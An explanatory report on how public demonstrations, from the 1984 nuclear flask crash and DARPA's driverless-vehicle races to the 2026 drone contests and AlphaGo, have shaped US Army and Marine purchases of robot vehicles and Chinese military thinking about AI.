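# How public capability demonstrations shape military demand for autonomous systems

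## What counts as a public demonstration, and how a military decides to buy

Armed forces have been trying for decades to get useful autonomous systems, meaning machines that carry out some part of a task, such as steering or choosing a target, without a person directing each step. Officers and politicians often first see these machines in public, at a race, in video from a war, or in results that a company publishes. A public demonstration is an event, video or result that somebody arranges or releases so that people outside the project see it. The demonstration effect is the difference it makes to what a military asks for, buys or writes into its doctrine (its official account of how it intends to fight), compared with what would have happened without it. Demonstrations since 2004 that may have had this effect include driverless-vehicle races, a program that beat the best Go players, a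 simulated dogfight, combat footage and drone contests, automated hacking, and public chatbots.

In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research for the US military and runs prize contests, held a desert race for driverless vehicles. None of the 15 entrants got even a tenth of the way. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced the winners of its second "Gauntlet" for small attack drones. According to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026), it planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them. These two contests don't establish that machines that succeed in public get orders and those that fail get nothing. The reasons depend on what a demonstration is and how a military buys things.

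### Experiments, tests and displays

People run an experiment, in the strict sense, to find out something they do not know. Stark and Marres, in *Put to the Test*, similarly define a test as an orchestrated attempt to reveal something's "potentially unknown properties or capacities". A demonstration may involve no unknown, because its organizers have often done the same thing many times in private and are showing it to convince others. Operational testing is stricter than an experiment or a demonstration, because people independent of the developer try the equipment under realistic conditions, on ground that neither the contractor nor the program's staff controls.

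In practice these terms overlap. *Making a show of it*, a 2025 paper on government innovation, treats experiments, demonstrations, displays of virtuosity and plain entertainment as related categories without sharp boundaries. It adds that an audience can be persuaded of something other than the machine's usefulness, such as the enterprise of the scientists who built it. In the computer science literature, according to the survey *Experiments in Computing*, the loosest sense of "experiment" is a feasibility demonstration, in which somebody builds a new tool and shows that it can do the task at all. Many results from AI laboratories are experiments in this sense. They can be sound and still leave open how often the tool would fail in mud, or against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

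The best-known example of a display that looks like a test comes from the nuclear power industry. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy flasks, which the public did not trust. The board had already dropped one at an angle chosen to exploit its weakest point, and had burned and crashed others, but Discover Magazine recounts that people still doubted the flasks. So in July 1984 the board ran a driverless train into a flask at 100 miles an hour on live television. *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (American Nuclear Society, 2020) reports that the locomotive weighed 140 tons and the flask 50, and that the pressure inside the flask fell by 0.29 pounds per square inch from 100. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if this did not convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything", a remark quoted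 at the start of Collins and Pinch's chapter *Crash!* (2002).

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, had already used the crash as a main example in a 1988 paper, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. Collins argues that specialists close to an experiment know how many choices went into it and dispute what the result means, while a television viewer sees a wrecked train and an intact flask, and the meaning seems clear without an expert. But the board had made choices here too. Amusing Planet's *The Nuclear Flask Train Crash Test* (2024) describes tiered stands, a live commentary, music over the loudspeakers, and the flask's wagon lying on its side across the track with its wheel assemblies already off, as if it had derailed. Viewers could not tell from the pictures whether attached wheels would have made the blow worse, which is a question for an engineer. The board itself had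 little to learn from the crash, since more conventional tests could have yielded most of the same knowledge, according to IFLScience's *On July 17 1984 Millions of People Tuned In*.

None of this means the flask is unsafe. The crash was evidence about one kind of accident, but viewers couldn't tell how much it showed about others.

Demonstrations of machines that drive, fly or hack can have staged conditions, which, like the missing wheels, make the task easier than it is in the field. Examples include perfect information about the opponent or a course the team already knows. Contests differ from the flask crash because nobody knows beforehand who will win. A contest can therefore embarrass its organizers, as the 2004 race did, and it teaches them something about the machines under the conditions of that day. The 2026 drone contests come closer to a proper test because military operators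 did the evaluating, although the office that runs the contests also steers the buying program.

### From research to fielding

The United States has a long official process for turning an idea into a weapon that units use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, traced one robot-driving system through much of this process in *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012). The system is a useful example because it did fairly well in demonstrations, but the Army never bought it.

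The path to a purchase starts with research, including prize contests. DARPA, a service laboratory or a company pays for work on a technique, and nobody promises to buy the result. Next, a contractor builds a prototype that officers can watch. For example, General Dynamics Robotic Systems had fitted the Army's navigation system to nine different vehicles and had shown repeatedly that it could avoid obstacles and follow a leading vehicle over varied ground at moderate speeds. It had not shown this at the higher speeds the Army required. About 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software was complete.

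The next step is the requirement, the military's formal statement that it needs the capability. In 2012, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (a group of senior officers) or someone acting for it generally had to validate this statement before a development effort could become a full acquisition program. The Pentagon tried several times to validate a requirement for a ground robot with this kind of autonomy but failed, at least partly because the Army's users kept changing their priorities.

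A purchase becomes a program of record when it has an approved requirement and its own line in the budget. Operational testing follows, close to the start of production, and then fielding, the delivery of working equipment to the units that will use it. The navigation system reached none of these stages. The Army canceled it in 2011, along with the vehicle meant to carry it, and expected to free about $2.5 billion over five years.

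At the research stage, a demonstration can attract money and competitors, and at the prototype stage it gives officers something to compare. Its largest effects probably begin with the requirement, when it changes what officers think is worth asking for. Those effects are also the hardest to trace, because nobody drafting a requirement has to name the demonstration that gave them the idea. By the time of operational testing, an earlier demonstration should not count, because the test is meant to replace the developer's evidence with someone else's.

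Demonstrations can also count against a system. Before the cancellation, the Army asked a "Red Team" of robotics experts to compare its navigation system with six others, including Google's driverless car. The team had ten days and judged each system by what it had demonstrated so far. Its members had watched many of those demonstrations in person, but they ran no field trials and, GAO reports, did not use test data. They found the Army's system no better than the rest at basic navigation and, with no requirement in place, saw no justification for spending more. They noted that it had driven off-road, while the commercial vehicles had kept almost entirely to paved roads. Successful demonstrations of other systems under easier conditions may therefore have helped make a combat system look redundant, though the lack of a requirement might have been enough to end it anyway.

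When commanders in the field state an urgent need, officials can validate it, find money and send out something that already works within 24 months. The ordinary route takes at least several years. A convincing demonstration should matter most in these urgent cases, because the buyer wants something that already exists. A purchase still isn't guaranteed. Commanders had stated urgent needs for robots to deal with roadside bombs, but officials ranked those needs too low to pursue, partly because the bomb sensors were immature. US law also lets a department give a company the production contract without a new competition if the company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeded.

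The 2012 picture of requirements is also out of date. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to the joint process for validating them and left most of that work to the individual services. By November 2026 officials were describing a shift from multi-year development to a "Warfighting Acquisition" model in a release carried by Newsroom America (*Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). With a shorter process, fewer people might ask for better evidence between a demonstration and an order. Fielding can still lag behind an order. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that 30,000 drones were being delivered (dpa-AFX, *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*, 2026), but two months later component shortages were slowing deliveries from the winners of the first Gauntlet (Roblin, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone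 Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026).

In China, purchases go through the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The commission's Equipment Development Department oversees them together with the services' equipment offices, and state-owned arms groups build most of what they buy. The stages are broadly similar, but China publishes much less about them. No itemized weapons budget goes before a legislature that might change it, and no auditor publishes reports like GAO's on canceled programs. Outsiders rely on tender notices, parades, military newspapers and the writings of PLA officers, so they can document a change in Chinese thinking far more easily than a change in Chinese purchases.

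### Who adopts after a showing

Scholars of military innovation have long assumed that armed forces learn by watching each other. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) names the "demonstration effects of innovating states" as one way news of new practices spreads. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made this idea more precise in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He defined an innovation's "demonstration point" as the moment when a first mover's actions first let other states reasonably know the innovation's full potential. For the atomic bomb, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can then try to copy or counter the innovation, or adjust their alliances.

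A military needs more than a demonstration to adopt a technology. Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, it needs the money to buy or build the technology. It also needs an organization that can absorb the changes in recruiting, training and operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The financial hurdle depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and is lower where the technology has civilian uses. The organizational hurdle is lower for a force that defines its job broadly and spends on experiments, and higher for an old force that resists change. One hurdle can be high while the other is low. Horowitz codes nuclear weapons as expensive but requiring little reorganization, and suicide terrorism as cheap but organizationally demanding.

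Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses the aircraft carrier as an example of a first mover overlooking a major use of its own invention. The British Navy, the best in the world with battleships, invented the carrier in 1918 but pictured its aircraft as spotters for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which changed naval warfare.

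*Book Review*, a student essay on Horowitz's book in the Yale Review of International Studies, objects that carriers evolved over decades, which makes it hard to identify a single demonstration point. It also argues that Horowitz defines organizational capacity so loosely that readers have to infer it from success, and that his theory gives too little weight to demand. North Korea, it points out, is among the poorest countries in the world and got the bomb because it wanted it badly enough. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli weighed adoption capacity against tactical incentive in a related dispute with Horowitz over suicide terrorism, which they continue in *Authors’ Response* (2015). The objection about demand is the most relevant here. If a threat is pressing enough, a military may buy with or without a demonstration, so people may credit a demonstration for a purchase it didn't cause.

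A race or a board game is also not a demonstration point in Horowitz's sense, because nobody has used the technology in combat and the audience sees at most a component. In 2018 Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity, and judged that its military use had not yet reached the stage of the tank's first appearance in the First World War. Small drones have since seen far more combat than the tank had at that stage. Still, the theory suggests that a public demonstration should affect purchases most when the machine is cheap, has a commercial supply chain and requires little organizational change, and least when it threatens the people who run the service, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

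### Telling cause from sequence

For each of the six cases, four questions help separate what the event caused from what was already under way. What did people see, and under what conditions? What had the military decided beforehand? Which documents or officials cite the event? What did the military then buy or field, and when?

The second question undoes the neat contrast between 2004 and 2026. The plan to buy about 60,000 drones came out with the results of the September contest, but dpa-AFX had already reported in June that the Pentagon would order 60,000 more drones in September. The number was there before the winners were. The September contest settled which companies would get the orders, and it may have raised the quality of what they sold. It did not create the purchase. (The first contest, which ended in March, could have influenced the June figure. That needs its own evidence.)

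A military may buy a system after a demonstration without the demonstration having caused the purchase. A war or a rival's program can prompt both, and officials tend to stage contests for things they already mean to buy. Officials with a budget to defend will also cite a famous event whether or not it changed anyone's mind. A citation in a speech two years later is therefore weak evidence of influence, while one in a planning document written soon after the event, by people with authority over money, is much stronger.

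A changed budget line is stronger evidence still, if somebody can compare the plans from before and after the event. The US services begin work on a budget well over a year before the money becomes available, so a large new line that appears a few weeks after a demonstration was probably already in preparation. The strongest sign is a plan that did not exist before the event, whose drafters name the event as their reason, and which then receives money. Even this is not proof, because the same officers might have reached the same plan a year later without the demonstration, in which case it affected only the timing.

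## The DARPA driverless-vehicle races and the US Army's robot vehicles

In 2000, more than three years before DARPA held its first driverless race, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making one-third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had called for the same share in the air as well as on the ground. Nobody expected it to happen literally, according to *Senators Love Robots* (2006), which quotes a verdict from the time that Warner had "fired his shotgun into the heavens" and got everybody's attention. The goal didn't require much autonomy, because it covered "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" and so would have counted a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio.

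The Army already had its own robot projects. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a review the Army requested, describes one that would let a vehicle follow a manned vehicle or a walking soldier, at first from up to a kilometer behind and later with a gap of up to 24 hours. Another project had driven vehicles cross-country in daylight, in good weather and over known ground. DARPA was funding prototype combat vehicles with no room for a crew, as well as research on off-road perception. The Army wanted much of this for Future Combat Systems, its plan for a new family of lighter vehicles, some with crews and some without, on a single network. The reviewers doubted that all the technology for even a follower vehicle would be ready in 2003–2006, when the program needed it.

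So the races did not create the demand for robot vehicles. DARPA's *Congressional Mandate*, a notice about the first contest, gives the one-third goal as a reason for choosing the subject. DARPA wanted ideas from people outside the usual contractors. "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course," its director, Anthony Tether, said after the first race (Route Fifty, *Online Extra*, 2004). DARPA's *Rules* for the contest offered the winner a million dollars but no government contract.

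### Three races

| Race | Course | Vehicles in the final | Finished | Winner's time | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None (best distance 7.4 miles) | None | $1 million, unclaimed |
| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, of which 4 within the 10-hour limit | 6 hours 53 minutes | $2 million |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | 60 miles in a mock city | 11 | 6 | Just over 4 hours | $2 million |

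The vehicles of 2004 were mostly ordinary pickups, sport utility vehicles and off-road buggies fitted with commercial parts. A satellite receiver gave the vehicle's position relative to the route, and radar, laser scanners or stereo cameras detected obstacles. The hard part was the software that had to use this data to control the steering, throttle and brakes. Carnegie Mellon University's Hummer, the favorite, lost its front sensors when it damaged its fender. Steering only by satellite positioning, it drifted off course, got stuck on a rock and caught fire trying to get free. TerraMax, a five-ton military truck from the manufacturer Oshkosh, could push concrete bunkers aside, but it stopped after 1.2 miles because its sensors produced more data than its operating system could handle. A pickup from a team funded partly by winnings from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* went 5.2 miles and stalled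 on a hill; its builders had set it never to press the accelerator more than halfway. Two of the 15 qualifiers withdrew before the start.

DARPA called the day a success anyway. Tether put the cost at about $13 million, prize included, and estimated that the teams' own work was worth at least four or five times as much. The next day the agency announced another race, according to its tenth-anniversary article (DARPA, 2014). The 2003 rules had already provided for roughly annual races until somebody won, but the prize grew because of the first race. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the Pentagon's acquisition chief had seen "great promise" in that race and let the agency double the money. This $1 million increase is the spending decision most directly tied to the 2004 event.

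For the 2005 race, DARPA received 195 applications, up from 106 in 2004, visited 118 teams and ran eight days of qualifying trials. All but one of the 23 finalists beat the best distance from 2004. Stanford University's Stanley, a reinforced Volkswagen, won at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. Its software combined sensor readings into a map of drivable ground and used the map to set direction and speed. The team had begun testing a rough but complete version in the desert ten months before the race, and Stanley had driven many hundreds of miles by itself. DARPA observed that every vehicle in the final was mechanically able to finish, so the competition was mostly about software.

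Accounts of the 2005 race disagree about whether four or five vehicles finished. DARPA's race website gives both counts: "Five teams completed the Grand Challenge; four of them under the 10 hour limit." Later summaries tend to repeat only one of them. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and the Gray Team's vehicle from Louisiana finished behind Stanley, well within the limit. The fifth vehicle, TerraMax, started late in the order because of its size. At sunset, about 80 miles in, officials stopped it for the safety of the crew in the chase vehicle. It sat in the desert overnight with its engine running, took on five gallons of diesel, and set off again at sunrise to complete the course. At its official average of 10.2 miles an hour, the whole course took it about 13 hours.

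DARPA said it had picked the 2005 route as the one most like the conditions that US forces met overseas, and reported to Congress that the finishers "demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles can cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. The course was hard, with more than 50 sharp turns, tunnels, and a narrow mountain descent beside a sheer drop. But it followed broken pavement, gravel utility roads and existing trails. DARPA had surveyed and prepared the route, set speeds for its sections, and gave the teams the details two hours before the start. The software therefore had to keep a vehicle on a path already known to be passable, rather than find a way across unmapped ground. No enemy jammed the satellite signals, dug ditches across the road or shot at the sensors, and a crew with a stop switch followed each vehicle. DARPA conceded in the same report that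 a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", particularly near soldiers and in cities.

The third race took place on a city course at a former air base in Victorville, California. The vehicles had to merge, park, pass and handle intersections in traffic with one another and with human-driven cars. DARPA billed the race as a set of simulated military supply missions. About 150 DARPA officials carrying copies of the 2007 California Driver Handbook judged the driving, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, won, and Stanford and Virginia Tech took the smaller prizes. Robots got stuck in traffic jams and two collided, and Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes TerraMax driving toward the old base store. Still, six vehicles finished the course, less than four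 years after none of the 15 vehicles in the first race had managed eight miles. William "Red" Whittaker, who led the winning team, told Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge* that "once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back."

The races may well have changed perceptions inside the Pentagon. In December 2005 DARPA parked the five finishers in the building's inner courtyard, and it later told Congress that such events promoted acceptance of ground robots. The next month Oshkosh showed the Army a self-driving version of its Palletized Load System, a large supply truck already in service, using technology from its race entry. DARPA had also consulted the commandant of the Marine Corps and the head of the Army's training and doctrine command before the 2005 race. But its report to Congress names no requirement that an officer wrote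 or changed because of the races, and no purchase that resulted from them. It says that some teams had plans, others were exploring interest, and the results were "expected to influence" military work. By 2014 DARPA was saying that the effects weren't easy to quantify.

### Out to Google and back

Civilian companies hired the people and adopted the technology much faster than the Army did. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless-car project, later renamed Waymo, in 2009 and hired from both Stanford's and Carnegie Mellon's teams. He recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Boss team, who later ran the project and then co-founded Aurora, which automates trucks. Bryan Salesky, another Boss engineer, co-founded Argo AI. Kyle Vogt, who as a student had worked on an entry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the 2004 race, co-founded Cruise.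 The technology included a spinning laser scanner with 64 sensors that scanned in every direction, built by Team DAD, a 2005 entrant. DARPA reported that the team was looking for military customers. The builder's company, Velodyne, sold the scanner to most of the teams that finished in 2007 and then to Google.

Car makers and universities had worked on automated driving long before 2004, so some version of the self-driving industry would probably exist without DARPA. But it would have had different founders and might have started some years later. In a 15-year retrospective, the trade site Army Technology found it ironic that a contest about military uses had put self-driving features into family cars while armies were still experimenting.

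Part of the explanation is that roads are easier to drive on than off-road terrain. They have lanes and rules, and a company can map them in advance and drive the same streets every day. Off-road, a vehicle has to judge what the ground is made of. Before the first race, DARPA's own off-road research vehicles had treated shallow puddles and tall weeds as impassable. The Urban Challenge, with its driver's handbook, had rewarded the skills that a taxi company needs.

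Google's car then came up in an Army decision. The Army had begun work on its Autonomous Navigation System in 2003, a year before the first race, and meant to install it in as many as 13 types of vehicle for Future Combat Systems. The Army dropped the vehicles before it dropped the system. According to GAO, it deferred one robot in 2007 and in 2009 canceled all the crewed types and two of the robot carriers. In 2010 it proposed a new multipurpose robot to carry the system, but canceled that robot in 2011. General Dynamics, the contractor, had to demonstrate the system on other vehicles because the intended ones weren't available. It also had to keep building to the original program's requirements after that program had ended.

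By then most of the hardware and software was done, but the most advanced software was still unfinished, including the software for driving at higher speeds and for safely following a soldier on foot. The Army had expected to spend another $50 million on development in fiscal year 2012. General Dynamics made a $35 million offer to finish the work it had already started, and the Army declined.

The Army's vice chief of staff was waiting for the "Red Team" to say whether to keep funding the Army's system. Of the functions the team listed, Google's car matched the Army's system only on road following. The team judged the systems on sensing, intelligence and behavior, modes and terrain, technical maturity, and cost. These criteria left out several features the Army had been paying for: sensors that are harder for an enemy to detect, satellite positioning that works in combat, and parts hardened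 against shock and electromagnetic interference. Military hardening was the biggest reason the Army's system cost about $250,000 per vehicle. The $150,000 figure for Google's car was based on a prototype that was not built for war.

On these terms the experts advised against further investment. The comparison gave the Army a respectable technical reason to stop the program, but Google was not solely responsible for ending it. Four of the six rivals were projects of military laboratories or a research institute, and the Army's system had neither a vehicle to go in nor a validated requirement. DARPA had held its races partly to speed up the development of military robots, but Google's system, a descendant of the 2005 winner, helped to end one such project.

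The one-third goal lapsed soon afterwards. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army had found ground robots useful for particular jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

### Trucks that follow, and the case for buying commercial

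Roadside bombs also kept the Army interested in driverless supply trucks. In 2017 it set up Expedient Leader-Follower, a project in which a soldier drives the first truck of a convoy and the others follow with nobody at the wheel. The following trucks do much less than Stanley did in 2005, but this approach suits a convoy much better because the driver in front makes all the difficult decisions about where to go. The project used Oshkosh's Palletized Load System, the same model that the company had automated for the January 2006 demonstration. This time the autonomy kits came from Robotic Research (now Forterra) and worked with software that the Army owned.

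By 2021 one transportation company had 60 of the leader-follower systems for testing. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* reports that the Army gave up on the project in 2023 and paid contractors to wind it down, which included turning the trucks back into ordinary ones and returning them to the force. Oshkosh had first shown the Army a self-driving Palletized Load System 17 years earlier.

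The Army still wanted driverless trucks, and now hoped to buy the technology ready-made. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, opened a competition for kits to convert existing military trucks, up to six within a year of the contract and 50 or more within 30 months. For a separate project on robot combat vehicles, the unit had already hired firms from the civilian self-driving business, including Kodiak Robotics, which automates freight trucks, and Applied Intuition. Kevin O'Brien, the technical lead for the unit's autonomy work, said uncrewed ground vehicles had undergone a revolution in the private sector over two decades. He wanted to bring the results back to the Pentagon, "where initial work was inspired by the DARPA Grand Challenges."

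Here an official with influence over contracts cites the races by name, but about 18 years after the event, and O'Brien's argument rests on what companies had done since. The argument is reasonable for supply trucks, because civilian firms had driven far more miles than any Army project could afford and military convoys spend much of their time on roads. It is weaker for a vehicle that has to scout ahead of tanks.

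In 2019 the Army planned three sizes of Robotic Combat Vehicle, from a light one that commanders could accept losing to a heavy one with a gun able to defeat any known enemy armor. Soldiers in a crewed vehicle would control them, and the vehicles would become more autonomous as the software improved. The Army ordered four light and four medium prototypes in January 2020, narrowed its efforts to the light vehicle in 2023, and settled on a single common chassis in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) quotes an official who said, after the Army tested off-road driving software in June 2024, that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy." The same official said the work was moving forward.

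That remark is about the closest thing on record to a measure of how the races and the civilian road trials affected officers' expectations. People in the Army expected more of off-road vehicles than the software could do, probably in part because they had spent two decades watching cars drive themselves where driving is easier. In this case, the disappointment came during a test, before the Army had bought a fleet.

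Technical trouble was at most part of the reason the program ended. Companies complained that the Army was assembling its robot piece by piece around government software that wasn't ready. Textron's Ripsaw 3 won the competition in early March 2025. At about the same time, Army leaders put the program on a list of cuts, and in May they stopped it. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* quotes an Army source who said the service still needed robotic combat vehicles but didn't want to choose one vendor and "pay almost $3 million per copy." The Congressional Research Service read the decision as more a change to a cheaper approach than an abandonment of the idea. The decision also ended the Army's plan to give the first unit its vehicles in fiscal year 2028.

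### RACER and the first orders

DARPA had meanwhile returned to off-road driving with its RACER program, which began in 2021 and funded software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle across country without satellite positioning or a prepared map. The main advance was in perception. Drivers don't brake at the crest of a hill because they know the road usually continues on the other side. RACER's software makes similar predictions about ground it can't yet see, using past data and current sensor readings, and slows the vehicle when the evidence is ambiguous. Retraining it for a new landscape takes about a day, compared with weeks for earlier systems.

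In October 2025 an Army engineer brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, demonstrated a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The next month, soldiers playing the enemy in a live exercise at the National Training Center in California sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Stuart Young, the program's manager, said human scouts would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometers into enemy territory to do this job. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), published in January, begins, "The promise of DARPA's Grand Challenge is being fulfilled 20 years later."

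DARPA is describing its own program there, in an article that also invites private equity firms to invest in the results. Still, the exercises are better evidence than the races were, because soldiers gave the vehicles their tasks, an opposing force was in the field, and nobody had laid out a course. If the promise was a vehicle that can cross open country by itself, DARPA can fairly claim to have kept it. But in 2004 the longer-term aim was to take soldiers out of dangerous work such as supply convoys, and an army has to own the vehicles to do that.

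By late 2026 the Army owned few robot vehicles. The clearest purchase to come out of RACER was made by the Marine Corps. In June 2026 it awarded a $20 million production contract to Overland AI, which grew out of RACER-funded research at the University of Washington, for about a dozen autonomous vehicles to be delivered in about nine months (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). The vehicles will first carry supplies for a mobile system that shoots down drones. Overland's chief executive, Byron Boots, said no ground-autonomy company had previously been the lead contractor on a US military production deal. By October the award had grown to $25 million and extended to the Army and Special Operations Command, according to *The First Robot Contract* (2026), a post on the investor blog Nexithon Technologies.

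Part of the money for Overland's technology came from the canceled Robotic Combat Vehicle program. The company developed its own off-road vehicle, ULTRA, under an $18.6 million contract for that program in 2024, according to ASDNews' *Overland AI scores 2m Army contract* (2026). Because money from programs that never reach the field can still fund ones that do, it is harder to say what any single race, test or cancellation caused.

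The Marines also have a larger order with a more established company, Oshkosh, the maker of TerraMax. It builds ROGUE-Fires, a missile launcher on a light truck chassis with no cab crew. SamSearch's *Marine Corps Awards $70.6M Contract for Expanded NMESIS Missile System* (2026) reports a May 2026 order for additional vehicles, with production running to September 2028. Forterra supplies a self-driving system for the vehicle, and the Marines have since hired Kodiak as well. Kodiak gained its experience with civilian freight trucks and is now working on a combat vehicle, which is the route O'Brien had argued for. Congress provided $59 million for the self-driving kits in fiscal year 2026, more than the Pentagon had asked for, according to Particle.news' *Marine Corps Awards Kodiak AI Contract to Integrate Autonomy on JLTV‑Based ROGUE‑Fires*. As in 2000, Congress wanted to move faster than the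 services, but this time it also provided money.

The Army is still mostly experimenting. In August 2025 it gave Forterra, Overland and Scout AI a total of about $15.5 million to make its light infantry vehicles drive themselves, with soldiers due to evaluate the prototypes the following May (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). A year later it chose six companies to build four prototypes each for carrying supplies forward and wounded soldiers back over the last stretch before the front line. It picked four firms for robots that breach obstacles: Caterpillar, IDV USA, and Forterra and Overland, which were also among the six.

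A contest does seem to have led directly to one small Army order. After soldiers ran missions with competing vehicles in the xTechOverwatch competition, the Army gave Overland $2 million to supply vehicles to the 1st Cavalry Division, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles*. Unlike DARPA's races, this competition was judged by the kind of people who would use the vehicles, and it was part of a program set up to produce an order.

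Officials and companies attribute the wider return of interest in ground robots more to the war in Ukraine than to DARPA's races. Boots mentioned the war when announcing the Marine contract. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that ground robots have proved useful to both sides there, and that the Pentagon has had more trouble adopting them than air or sea drones, partly because of rough terrain and obstacles. The races look more important for supply, because they helped train engineers and start companies, so firms were able to offer ground robots when the war made officers want them.

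Harper described another public showing, which the Pentagon scheduled for October 2026 at a training camp in North Dakota to add ground vehicles to its new online marketplace for drones. Service members would operate the machines in "realistic field conditions", and the makers of the best performers might be asked to bid for prototype work. The Army's supply and casualty vehicles face a longer process. Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026) reports that they go through a series of demonstrations, then an operational assessment with an Army unit at the beginning of 2027, and that the Army will use the soldiers' feedback in deciding whether to put any into production.

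## AlphaGo and Chinese military thinking since 2016

Unlike the vehicles in DARPA's races, which an army might want to own, AlphaGo was built to play a board game. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, designed it for Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a grid. AlphaGo used neural networks (software that learns patterns from examples), some to choose moves and others to judge positions. According to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017), it learned from the games of human experts and from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat South Korea's Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one. The day after the match ended, the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2016) reported that most top players in China and Korea had accepted the machine's strength. The exception was Ke Jie, the young Chinese world number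 one, who still expected to win. Ke played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 and lost.

Chinese officials watched the first game at Wuzhen (Fortune, 2017), but the Chinese public couldn't watch it live. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) reports that shortly beforehand, the government told media outlets that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form, without exception". Some sites got around the ban by copying the moves onto their own boards, according to The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*. Kania suggests that the government may have been sensitive about Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and spying. This seems likelier than an attempt to hide a national defeat, because official media covered the event extensively and officers could easily learn the result.

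### What PLA writers took from the match

The PLA describes its modernization in three stages. Stokes (2024) testified to a US congressional commission that mechanization means fielding modern equipment, informatization means linking it to networks such as GPS, and intelligentization means integrating AI, quantum computing, big data and other new technologies. Intelligentized warfare is the form of war the PLA expects in the third stage, with AI central to weapons and command.

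Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, collected the documents that connect this idea to Go. The best is a workshop summary that *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) cites repeatedly. The workshop covered the Lee match and "the Intelligentization of Military Command and Decision-Making", and the journal *China Military Science* published the summary on April 2, 2016, less than three weeks after the last game. Participants came from the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission directly, and from the PLA's universities for senior officers and for defense technology.

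The workshop is good evidence that the match got the PLA's attention, because it was held soon afterward and the match was named in it. It is weaker evidence that the match influenced spending, because the people Kania describes were thinkers and academics. The workshop also doesn't fully support Kania's claim that AlphaGo seemingly "captured the PLA's imagination at the highest levels".

Other writers developed the comparison between Go and war. In January 2017, Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, asked in an article whether AI would command future wars. In June, two weeks after Ke Jie's second and deciding loss, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, whether AI could replace commanders. They compared the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. According to Kania, influential PLA strategists thought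 AlphaGo had shown that a machine could do the kind of complex analysis war requires, perhaps better than a person.

On March 18, 2016, three days after the Lee match ended, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote on the PLA's news website about a battlefield "singularity," the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. Commanders can then no longer approve each action (being "in the loop") and only supervise ("on the loop"), while machines do most of the fighting. The date suggests a link with the match, but Chen's argument doesn't follow from it. He was concerned with speed, whereas AlphaGo beat Lee by choosing better moves in a game slow enough for both sides to think.

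People with more authority over command and research gave other reasons for their interest. In an August 2016 article about Xi Jinping's remarks while inspecting the joint command center, the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the commission's Science and Technology Commission, said in March 2017 that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization" and that AI would bring a profound military revolution. He warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In the remarks Kania quotes, Liu credits rapid advances in AI generally, which may include AlphaGo.

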